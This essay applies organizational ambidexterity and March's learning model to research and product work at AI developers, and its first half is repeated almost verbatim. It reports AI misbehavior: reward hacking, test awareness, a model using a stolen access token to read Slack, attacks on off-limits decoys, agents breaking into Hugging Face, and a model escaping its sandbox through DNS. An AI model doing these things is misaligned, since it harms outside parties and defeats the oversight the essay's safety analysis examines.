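# Organizational ambidexterity and the boundary between research and product at AI developers

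## Research work and product work at an AI developer

Organizational ambidexterity is an organization's ability to explore and exploit at the same time. In management research, exploration means search, variation, experiment and discovery, whose returns are uncertain and often distant. Exploitation means refinement, selection, production and execution, whose returns are surer and come sooner. Hill (2023), in *Organizational Ambidexterity*, a guide to the research literature, traces the metaphor of two equally skilled hands to Robert Duncan, who applied it to organizations in 1976, and the terms exploration and exploitation to a 1991 article by James March. Starting an innovation project and putting it into practice make competing demands on how a company organizes itself, and Duncan proposed a design that could cope with both.

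The companies that build the most capable AI models face an acute version of Duncan's problem. OpenAI and Anthropic train models whose abilities nobody can fully predict, while also running services that customers expect to work consistently. The same model is often both a research subject and a product. Very little published work applies ambidexterity theory to safety at these companies, so classifying their activities as exploration or exploitation is mostly a matter of interpretation.

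### From experiment to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a convenient example because the company published a good deal about the weeks before the launch. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's policy statement of November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages, though the actual path has more steps. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). During internal deployment, it tests their alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend and respond to human oversight) and watches their behavior closely. During external deployment, it guards against misuse and misalignment at scale.

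Work on a new model starts with small experiments. A few researchers train small models to compare data mixtures or training methods, and they succeed if they learn which ideas deserve a larger budget, though most ideas don't. A failed run uses some computing time, but the researchers still learn from it, so they note the result and change the setup. This is a clear example of exploration. Small runs are also useful later. In August 2026, OpenAI had its largest planned run on hold and was training at smaller scale first to study model behavior and check its safeguards, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

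The chosen recipe then goes into pretraining, in which a model learns patterns from a very large body of text and other data. A training team and infrastructure engineers usually share responsibility for the model at this stage. Astra came out of OpenAI's largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic) at a site in Texas, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). Engineers watch for hardware faults and sudden jumps in error, and when something breaks they restart from the last saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Work done for research can therefore be much like routine production, and a research department does both kinds of work, exploration and exploitation.

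Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Researchers usually run this step and count it a success when the model improves on tasks outside its training set. A typical failure is reward hacking, in which the model earns high scores without achieving the intended outcome. Researchers find this failure useful because it reveals a weakness in the grader. In much of this training, the model can run code and use other tools, so the work needs a large research environment, meaning the computing systems a company uses to train and evaluate models, which are separate from those that serve customers.

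Evaluation teams, often with outside testers, then test what the model can do and what it tends to do. A high score can be bad news. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had been trained on some of those flaws, so its staff built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported.

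A hazard is a property of a system or activity that can cause harm, whether or not it has yet done so. The skill of OpenAI's Astra model at breaking into well-defended software was a hazard even without a victim. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capability. At that level, its Preparedness Framework (the company's rules for dangerous capabilities) requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework's requirement acts as a release gate, a decision point at which a model must meet stated conditions before wider use.

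Outside testers may have little time at this stage. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released at launch. At the highest reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

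Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, often before release. At this stage, engineers across the company use the model and judge it by whether it gets their work done. For Astra, OpenAI first ran alignment evaluations that could block internal deployment, then restricted the model's use for an initial period before making it more widely available as a coding agent. To try to forecast what would go wrong, OpenAI staff took 54,218 past tasks from Codex, the company's coding tool, kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, and had Astra produce a new ending while another model simulated the responses of the software tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's endings as serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34, a user had asked about duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a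 secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI treats these figures mainly as a signal about risk inside the company, since customers use the model differently.

A small outside group gets the model next. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organizations and reserved the model's most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. Semafor reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) that the purpose was to let businesses address vulnerabilities, and compared the move to Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model. Product and security staff usually run a preview alongside the researchers. They hope that people who use the model in ways the company did not anticipate will report problems while there is still time to tighten a safeguard or delay the wider launch.

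After public release, the work turns mostly to exploitation, which means serving the same model to many people reliably and at an acceptable cost. The model and responsibility for it pass to the teams that run the service, a transfer called a handoff. Those teams also need what earlier teams learned about the model, and in Astra's case some of that knowledge was passed on. OpenAI based the system that monitors customers' use of Astra on the one it had built for its own staff. The monitor is one of Astra's production safeguards, which are the classifiers, system prompts (standing instructions to the model), reviews and monitoring used when a model is serving customers. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the customer may have to review the action before the work continues. OpenAI says that the task stops in software that uses Astra through OpenAI's programming interface.

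The model's use continued to change after launch. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Delays can also occur before launch. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 (*Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, 2026).

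### Two sets of habits

Researchers and operations staff can see the same event differently. In one test described in OpenAI's system card, staff took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and planted an off-limits decoy target in the equipment around each one. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards and at maximum reasoning effort, mounted a substantial attack on the decoys 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. In a test, that rate is a valuable measurement. If Sol had attacked an off-limits target on a customer's network even once, the company would have had to handle it as an incident by cutting off access, notifying people and writing a report.

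Research habits grow out of the need for measurements like that one. Researchers remove safeguards to see the underlying behavior. They alter the setup when the question changes, drop unpromising runs with little formality, and may leave the reasons in a notebook or a chat thread. They tend to bend rules that get in the way of a good question. Much of this is healthy, because researchers who needed a signed form to try anything would find out very little.

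Operational discipline consists of fixed procedures, change control (nobody alters a working system without review), monitoring, incident response and the authority to stop work. People who practice it assume they already know roughly what the system should do, and they treat a departure from that behavior as a problem to contain first and study afterwards.

OpenAI brought much of this discipline into its research environment after July 2026, when agents it was testing, which did not include Astra, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The company halted frontier-model work in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited route for running code, then staff reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Under a new alarm rule, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research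 teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. I think pausing by default matters more than the exact time limit.

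## Research work and product work at an AI developer

Organizational ambidexterity is an organization's ability to explore and exploit at the same time. In management research, exploration means search, variation, experiment and discovery, whose returns are uncertain and often distant. Exploitation means refinement, selection, production and execution, whose returns are surer and come sooner. *Organizational Ambidexterity* (Hill, 2023), a guide to the research literature, traces the metaphor of two equally skilled hands to Robert Duncan, who applied it to organizations in 1976, and the terms exploration and exploitation to a 1991 article by James March. Starting an innovation project and putting it into practice make competing demands on how a company is organized, and Duncan proposed a design that could cope with both.

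The companies that build the most capable AI models face an acute version of Duncan's problem. OpenAI and Anthropic train models whose abilities nobody can fully predict, and they also run services that customers expect to work consistently. The same model is often both a research subject and a product. Very little published work applies ambidexterity theory to safety at such companies, so classifying their activities as exploration or exploitation is mostly a matter of interpretation.

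### From experiment to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a convenient example because the company published a good deal about the weeks before the launch. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's policy statement of November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages, though the actual path has more steps. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). During internal deployment, it tests their alignment and watches their behavior closely. During external deployment, it guards against misuse and misalignment at scale. Alignment means, roughly, that a model behaves as its developers intend and responds to human oversight.

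Research starts with small experiments. A few researchers train small models to compare data mixtures or training methods. They succeed if they learn which idea deserves a larger budget, and most ideas don't. A run that goes wrong uses some computing time, but the researchers still learn from it, note the result and change the setup. This is exploration in its simplest form. Small runs are also useful later. In August 2026 OpenAI had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and was training at smaller scale to study model behavior and check its safeguards first, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

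The chosen recipe then goes into pretraining, in which a model learns patterns from a very large body of text and other data. A training team and infrastructure engineers usually share responsibility for the model at this stage. OpenAI trained Astra in its largest run to date, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic) at a site in Texas, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). Engineers watch for hardware faults and sudden jumps in error, and when something breaks they restart from the last saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Pretraining is research by purpose, but the work can resemble running a factory, so a research department does some exploitation as well as exploration.

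In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Researchers usually run this stage and count it a success when the model improves on tasks outside its training set. A typical failure is reward hacking, in which the model earns high scores without achieving the intended outcome. Researchers find this failure useful because it reveals a weak grader. Much of this training lets the model run code and use other tools, which requires a large research environment. This environment consists of the computing systems in which a company trains and evaluates models, separate from the systems that serve customers.

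Evaluation teams, often with outside testers, then test what the model can do and what it tends to do. A high score can be bad news. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra had seen some of those flaws during training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

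That skill is a hazard, meaning a property of a system or activity that can cause harm, whether or not it has yet done so. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability. At that level, its Preparedness Framework (the company's rules for dangerous capabilities) requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Such a rule acts as a release gate, a decision point where a model must meet stated conditions before it moves to wider use.

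Outside testers may have little time at this stage. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI released at launch, reports that Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage by AI systems, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 50.6% of samples. Because of this high rate of awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

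Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, often before release. Engineers across the company use the model and judge it by whether it gets their work done. OpenAI required Astra to go through alignment evaluations that could block internal deployment, then restricted its use for an initial period before making it more widely available as a coding agent. The company also tried to forecast what would go wrong by replaying 54,218 past tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding tool. Staff kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn and had Astra produce a new ending while another model simulated the responses of the software tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's endings as serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user had asked about duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted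 a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI treats these figures mainly as a signal about risk inside the company, since customers use the model differently.

A small outside group gets the model next. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations and reserved its most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. Semafor reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) that the purpose was to let businesses address vulnerabilities, and compared the move to Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model. Product and security staff usually run a preview alongside the researchers. They hope to learn of problems from people who use the model in ways the company did not anticipate, while there is still time to tighten a safeguard or delay the wider launch.

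After public release, the work turns mostly to exploitation, which means serving the same model to many people reliably and at an acceptable cost. The teams that run the service take over the model and responsibility for it, a transfer called a handoff. They also need what the earlier teams learned, and in Astra's case some of that knowledge was passed on. OpenAI based the system that monitors customers' use of Astra on the one it had built for its own staff. This monitor is one of the production safeguards, which are the classifiers, system prompts (standing instructions to the model), reviews and monitoring applied when customers use a model. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the customer may have to review the action before the work continues. OpenAI says that the task stops in software that uses Astra through its programming interface.

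The way the model is used keeps changing after launch. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Some models are delayed before release. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to gain time to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame.

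### Two sets of habits

People in research and people in operations can interpret the same event differently. For one test in OpenAI's system card, staff chose the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and planted a decoy target in the surrounding equipment. Models were allowed to attack the assigned problem but not the decoy. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards and at maximum reasoning effort, mounted a substantial attack on the decoys 55.4% of the time. Astra never did. In a test, Sol's rate is a valuable measurement. If Sol had done the same thing once on a customer's network, the company would have had to treat it as an incident, cut off access, notify people and write a report.

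Research habits grow out of the need for measurements like that one. Researchers deliberately remove safeguards to see the underlying behavior. They alter the setup when the question changes, drop unpromising runs informally, and may record the reasons only in a notebook or a chat thread. They tend to bend rules that get in the way of a good question. Much of this is healthy, because researchers who needed a signed form before trying anything would learn very little.

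Operational discipline consists of fixed procedures, change control (review before anyone alters a working system), monitoring, incident response and the authority to stop work. It assumes that people already know roughly what the system should do, and that any departure from that is a problem to contain first and study afterwards.

OpenAI brought a good deal of this discipline into its research environment after July 2026, when agents it was testing, which did not include Astra, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The company halted frontier-model work in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited route for running code, and staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Under a rule also set at that time, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research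 teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The default matters more than the time limit, because a researcher who sees something odd will often let the run finish before looking into it, and under this rule unresolved doubt is enough to stop the run.

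An incident on September 20 soon tested the arrangement. A model in training used a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, to get out of its isolated network. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A team following only research habits would have seen the episode as a surprising and perhaps interesting result.

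OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and acknowledges that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". IT之家 reported that the company also uses safety cases and accepts that its demand for stronger evidence slows releases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

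### Why the path loops back

Data from products in use also feeds back into research. OpenAI builds some of its safety evaluations from difficult cases in production data, and it tests factual accuracy on de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged errors. Developers also train new models on some customers' conversations, depending on the product and the customer's settings.

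AI developers also use released models for research. GPT-5.6 Sol, already on the market, rated how realistic the simulated Codex tasks looked, and another earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, checked Astra's written reasoning for signs that it was acting on guesses about how its overseers would grade it. A flaw in an old product could therefore distort a company's assessment of its next one.

People also use unreleased models for real work. Exame reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with help from a research version of Anthropic's Claude. The communities behind the proof-checking software Lean and its library Mathlib said they had verified it. According to IT之家, OpenAI staff can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. A mistake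 by a model with that access can do damage even when no customer is involved.

Some models may only ever be deployed internally. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who see a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. One option under discussion at the companies is to keep future frontier models internal, though neither has announced such a decision for its whole next generation. Commenting on the idea, an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted by IBTimes UK in *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

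### Two questions about safety

Scholars built ambidexterity theory to explain how companies perform. Hill describes the field's central problem as how organizations can explore and exploit effectively when both probably affect long-run performance but compete for scarce resources. Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman, two of the field's leading figures, wrote that "organizational ambidexterity is about survival", meaning the company's survival. A developer could do excellent research, ship products on time, prosper for decades and still seriously harm people outside the company, and it would count as a success by the theory's usual measures. The theory offers a vocabulary for the two kinds of work and designs for combining them, but any claim that those designs also make a company safer needs separate evidence.

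One safety question at the boundary between research and product is how a company loses knowledge of a hazard when work changes hands. That knowledge can be very specific. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra hard hacking problems in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Anyone who writes instructions for a customer's agent would want to know this, but would not learn it from the words "better aligned" in a launch summary.

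The second question is when research habits should give way to operational discipline. The July break-in and the September breach in 2026 both began in research work, so release, the traditional point, now looks too late. The size of a run is not a sufficient guide either. When OpenAI described its precautions on September 1, it had already restarted its large reinforcement learning run under new security requirements but was still holding back some small experimental runs.

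## March's model of exploration and exploitation

Organizations that learn from experience tend to get better at exploiting what they already know how to do and to stop exploring alternatives. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) explained this tendency without assuming that anyone is lazy or shortsighted. People repeat what has worked, and they can tell sooner and with more certainty whether exploitation has worked than whether exploration has.

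March, an organization theorist at Stanford, supported the argument with two small mathematical models. In the first, people learn from an organization's rules while the rules change in response to what those people believe. In the second, organizations compete to come first. March wrote about organizations in general, so applying his models to hazards at AI developers goes beyond his work. The first model is still useful for thinking about how a company loses knowledge of a hazard, because correct beliefs can vanish from the simulated organization even though everyone in it is learning.

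### Why exploitation crowds out exploration

A team that refines an existing product usually finds out quickly whether a change helped, and the benefit appears in the team's own work. Basic research takes longer, its outcomes are less certain, and its benefits often go to another part of the organization or to outsiders. Managers who divide money and staff according to past experience therefore have much clearer evidence about exploitation and tend to favor it, even when exploration would benefit the organization more in the long run.

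The advantage also builds on itself. March points out that performance depends on both an activity's potential and the organization's current skill at it. As an invented example, suppose performance is potential multiplied by skill. An old method with a potential of 5 and skill of 90% yields 4.5, while a new method with a potential of 10 and skill of 30% yields 3. A sensible manager chooses the old method, so the team gets even better at it and never practices the new one enough to reach 45% skill, where it would match the old method's original 4.5.

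An organization can also fail in the opposite way, by paying for one experiment after another without developing any of them far enough to benefit. Daniel Levinthal and March named both patterns in *The Myopia of Learning* (1993). In a failure trap, the organization drops a disappointing new idea for another, which also disappoints because nobody stays with it long enough to become good at it. In a success trap, early success leads the organization to repeat what it does well until it has little skill at anything else. Theorists of ambidexterity later proposed ways to avoid both traps, such as assigning exploration and exploitation to separate units or having people divide their time between them.

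A safety team could fall into either trap. If its tests catch a familiar kind of misbehavior, such as cheating on coding tasks, each catch is a reason to build more tests like them, and nobody becomes skilled at finding other kinds. A team in a failure trap would adopt a new evaluation method for every model and never use one long enough to learn what its scores mean.

### The mutual-learning simulation

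March's first model is a computer simulation. It represents reality as 30 facts, each set at random to 1 or −1 with equal probability. Fifty people each hold a belief about every fact. A belief can be 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means no opinion, and all three values are equally likely at the start. The average person therefore begins with about ten correct beliefs, ten wrong ones and no opinion on the other ten facts.

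The organization has its own list of 30 beliefs, which March calls the organizational code. The code represents the procedures, norms and rules in which an organization stores its beliefs. It starts at 0 on every fact.

In each period, people learn from the code. Where the code has a nonzero value that differs from a person's belief, that person adopts the value with probability p1, the socialization rate. Where the code is at 0, nobody's belief changes. At p1 = 0.9 people adopt the code's value almost at once, and at p1 = 0.1 they take ten periods on average.

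In the same period, the program updates the code using the beliefs of everyone who is right about more facts than the code is. If the majority of this group agrees with the code on a fact, the code's entry for that fact stays the same. If the majority disagrees, the code keeps its old entry with probability (1 − p2)^k, where p2 is the code-learning rate and k is the number of people in the group who differ from the code on that fact minus the number who agree with it.

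Suppose six better-informed people disagree with the code about a fact and two agree, so k is 4. At p2 = 0.1, the code keeps its belief for another period with probability 0.9^4, or about 0.66. At p2 = 0.5, the probability is about 0.06. The code therefore changes faster when the majority is larger or when p2 is higher.

The simulated people do not observe reality or talk to each other. Their beliefs become more accurate only because the code copies the beliefs of people who happen to know more, including some of their mistakes, and everyone else copies the code. Rodan (*Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, 2005) regards this as one of the article's most important and least noticed insights, because it means people who could not learn alone can learn as members of a suitable organization.

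### Slow and fast learners

March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of settings and averaged the results. As long as nobody leaves and reality stays the same, every run ends with the people and the code holding identical beliefs. Learning then stops, even if some of those beliefs are wrong, because the code can learn only from people who disagree with it.

Organizations that socialize their members slowly have more knowledge at equilibrium than those that socialize them quickly. Knowledge is highest by far when socialization is slow and the code learns quickly. When socialization is fast, knowledge is higher if the code learns slowly.

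The main result arises from a conflict between the interests of the individual and those of the organization. The code is usually more accurate than the average person's beliefs, so each individual gains by adopting it quickly. But each time someone does, the organization has one fewer person who could have corrected the code.

March also tried groups in which some people had a socialization rate of 0.9 and the rest a rate of 0.1. These mixed groups ended up with more knowledge than groups in which everyone learned at the same average rate. Slow learners supplied most of the useful variety, but fast learners gained most of the resulting knowledge. March noted that if people can choose how quickly to conform, they have no obvious reason to be slow when others are fast, so an organization may end up with too few slow learners.

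### How long a dissenting belief survives

If one person disagrees with the code about one fact, and the code holds the opposite view for three periods, the person keeps the dissenting belief with probability 1 − p1 in each period and (1 − p1)^3 over all three. The probability over all three periods is 0.729 when socialization is slow (p1 = 0.1) and 0.001 when it is fast (p1 = 0.9). Having more dissenters helps little when socialization is fast. If five people hold the belief, the chance that at least one still holds it after three periods is above 99% at the slow rate and about 0.5% at the fast rate.

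The same arithmetic gives a rough picture of what can happen to a minority worry at an AI developer. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a new model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, while the accepted view at the company is that the model is safe to release. The release review is three weeks away, and each week counts as one period. If staff adopt accepted views quickly (a high p1), the evaluator will probably have dropped the suspicion before the review, even if it is correct and nobody has tried to suppress it. This is only an analogy, and March's work does not indicate what p1 would be at a real company.

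A correct belief must also enter the code before its last holder gives it up. Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, analyzed a simpler version with a single fact, a code that is wrong about it and one person who is right. In each period, the code adopts the correct view with probability q, which corresponds to p2. If it does not, the dissenter conforms with probability p, in which case the correct view is permanently lost. If neither happens, the process repeats in the next period. The code eventually adopts the correct view with probability q / (p + q − pq).

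| Socialization rate | Dissent survives three periods against an unchanging code | Correct view wins if the code learns slowly (q = 0.1) | Correct view wins if the code learns quickly (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.729 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.91 |

In March's model, an organizational code that learns quickly from its members almost makes up for fast socialization. If this carries over to companies, one that acts on concerns within days can have staff who conform quickly without losing much, while one that takes months will lose many of those concerns before it acts on them.

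Jo's formula for two dissenters helps explain why mixed groups do well. With q at 0.1, the correct view wins with probability 0.23 if both people have a socialization rate of 0.5. If one has a rate of 0.1 and the other 0.9, the average is the same but the probability rises to 0.53, nearly all of it due to the slow learner.

A lone dissenter has much more difficulty changing the code in March's original version. The dissenter must hold more accurate beliefs overall than the code, and most of the better-informed group must also reject the code's belief on the point in question. A specialist who is right about one hazard but wrong about many other facts has no influence. Jo's version also does not reproduce March's finding that fast socialization works better when the code learns more slowly, probably because Jo's code can copy only correct beliefs, whereas March's can also copy the mistakes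 of well-informed people.

### New people and a changing reality

Newcomers can also bring disagreement into the organization. In another version of the simulation, each person leaves with a certain probability in each period and is replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. Moderate turnover improves the code's knowledge when socialization is fast, but turnover reduces it when socialization is slow, because the organization already has enough variety and loses people before they have learned much. The newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, and they help only because some of their beliefs differ from the code and happen to be right.

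March then let reality change by giving every fact a 2% chance of switching to its opposite in each period, so about three facts changed every five periods. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose for a while and then fell to the level of chance, because people's beliefs and the code had come to match each other and stopped changing while reality continued to change. With 10% turnover per period, the organization kept a moderate level of knowledge.

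This version seems closest to the situation of an AI developer, whose knowledge can go out of date with every new model. In OpenAI's decoy tests, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the off-limits targets and the newer Astra never did. Anyone who expected Astra to behave like Sol would have been wrong, and the next error could easily be the more dangerous one of expecting a model to leave such targets alone when it will attack them.

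Rodan, who had access to March's original program, examined turnover in more detail. In a stable environment, the best rate was about 1% per period, which raised knowledge by 8% on average compared with no turnover. In a changing environment, the best rate raised knowledge by 42%. Fast socialization also stopped being harmful once turnover passed roughly 3% in the stable case and 10% in the changing one, because new people then brought in enough variety for the organization to teach them quickly. Jo's equations show a related pattern in an organization with one member and both learning rates at 0.5. The best turnover rate is about 14% if reality has a 2% chance of being randomly redrawn each period, and about 26% if that chance is 10%. These percentages mean little for a real company, but their direction agrees with March's result.

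Rodan also added experiments, in which a person replaces a belief with a random guess. When people could experiment on any fact, the organization kept learning in a changing environment, although constant experimentation made them discard too much of what they knew. When they could experiment only on facts about which the code contained no belief, knowledge in the changing environment stayed below 10% even with slow socialization. Everyone tested the same open questions without rechecking the settled ones. By analogy, an AI developer that investigates only the questions it considers open might never retest an old belief that its sandboxes are secure.

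### Corrections to the simulation

March's graph of uniform groups covers socialization rates from 0.1 to 0.9. Mitomi and Takahashi (2015), in *A Missing Piece of Mutual Learning Model of March (1991)*, simulated rates below and above that range and found that average knowledge is highest at an intermediate rate rather than at the slowest. When people learn too slowly, the organization often locks into a fixed set of beliefs and learning suffers. This may happen because, under March's rules, the code has no better-informed group to learn from once it is more accurate than every member, so it stays the same until a member overtakes it.

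Mitomi and Takahashi also found that the high level of knowledge occurs while beliefs are still changing, whereas March had measured uniform groups after they settled. They add that the best rate may be common in practice, which simulation alone cannot rule out. The correction means that a company worried about losing dissent would not solve the problem by isolating people from the shared rules. Staff who ignored every written finding would keep disagreeing, but they would not learn what their colleagues had discovered.

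A larger problem is that March's main result depends on what people believe at the start. Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, rebuilt the simulation and ran it 10,000 times for each setting. They reproduced the result when people began with random beliefs. It reversed when they overwrote 15% of each person's beliefs with wrong ones, a fairly small change that leaves the average person right on about 28% of the facts and wrong on about 43%. Groups of mostly slow learners then ended with about 17% of the facts right, compared with about 35% for groups of mostly fast learners. Both did far worse than groups that started with random beliefs, which got more than 70% right.

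The reversal happens because the code fills with errors early. After two periods it is right about only 7% of the facts and wrong about 84%, so even badly informed people have more accurate beliefs than the code and continue to shape it. The longer slow learners are exposed to such a code, the more of their correct beliefs they lose. This finding complicates applying March's advice to AI. When a hazard is new, most people at a company may share a mistaken assumption about it. Patience with dissent would then not be enough, and the company would need better information from another source, such as an outside tester or a new experiment.

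Mitomi's *R program of March's (1991) mutual learning model* describes the original simulation model as vaguely formulated because it uses little mathematical notation. Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, found that March's published description did not match the program that produced his results. Chanda and colleagues had also discovered steps in the program that the article never mentions, but leaving them out changed the numbers only slightly. The general pattern therefore seems more reliable than any particular value on March's graphs.

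Even the general pattern depends on the kind of model. Chanda and colleagues contrast their results with a 2012 study by Hart Posen and Levinthal, in which a single decision-maker chooses among slot machines with unknown payoffs. In that study, an even split between exploration and exploitation worked best in a stable environment, and more exploitation worked better when the payoffs changed. Slow socialization helps in March's simulation by preserving differences in belief among colleagues, which a single decision-maker doesn't have.

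### Competition to come first

March's second model shows why exploration may still survive. It treats an organization's performance on a given occasion as a random draw from a bell curve, and only the best performer wins. An organization facing N identical rivals has a 1/(N + 1) chance of winning. March asked how learning changes this chance by altering the organization's average performance or its variance, meaning how much its performance varies between occasions.

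Higher average performance helps against a single rival, but variance makes no difference. With two or more rivals, greater variance also helps, and it matters more as the number of rivals grows. As that number approaches infinity, the average becomes irrelevant.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each rival's performance has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The best of 100 such rivals typically scores about 2.5, so an organization needs about that score to win. An organization identical to its rivals exceeds it about 0.6% of the time. Raising its average by 0.5 increases the chance to 2.3%, and doubling its variance instead increases it to 3.9%. Against a single rival, the same rise in the average would increase the chance of winning from 50% to 64%, while doubling the variance would leave it at 50%.

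Learning often makes performance less variable, because people standardize their work and make fewer mistakes. That protects an organization from finishing last, but it can also remove the unusually good results that would have put it first. Several independent projects may therefore beat one well-coordinated project in a contest for first place, even if their average result is worse. March expected weaker competitors to gamble on more variable strategies, which would force stronger ones to do the same.

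Only a few companies compete to build the most capable AI models, far fewer than in the model's extreme case, but variance helps even with two rivals. A developer that has fallen behind and cares greatly about being first would therefore have a reason to try riskier methods. Operational discipline would seem to hurt its chances, since it makes results more predictable. High variance makes both exceptional successes and exceptionally bad results more likely, but in March's model the only penalty for a terrible result is failing to win.

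### Harm and the cost of trials

Neither model includes harm. The simulation measures knowledge as the share of 30 equally weighted facts that an organization gets right. An organization that is right about 29 of them scores about 97%, whether its one mistake concerns the colors customers like or an AI model's tendency to attack outside computers. A safety team would care much more about the second mistake than about the overall score.

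The program also uses the truth to determine who is better informed. A company has to rely on substitutes such as seniority, reputation or past results, which can fail badly. Rodan's simulated organization could not learn at all when it chose its influential members purely by length of service, or when it gave people's old successes as much weight as their recent ones.

Trials in these simulations have no side effects. March's simulated people never act on the world, and in Rodan's version the only loss from a failed experiment is a correct belief. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, by contrast, a trial damaged a company that had no part in it. March recognized that what is good for an organization may be bad for the society around it, but he left society out of both models. A developer therefore cannot use his results to decide how many dangerous experiments to run.

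They do give a reason to let people go on disagreeing, which is a different and usually much safer kind of exploration. The simulation cannot separate the two kinds because it does not distinguish what people believe from what they do. In a real company, an engineer can follow a containment rule from the first day and still doubt its assumptions a year later. The company can therefore socialize people into the rule quickly to protect outsiders, but into the assumptions slowly, so that people keep doubts that might improve the rule.

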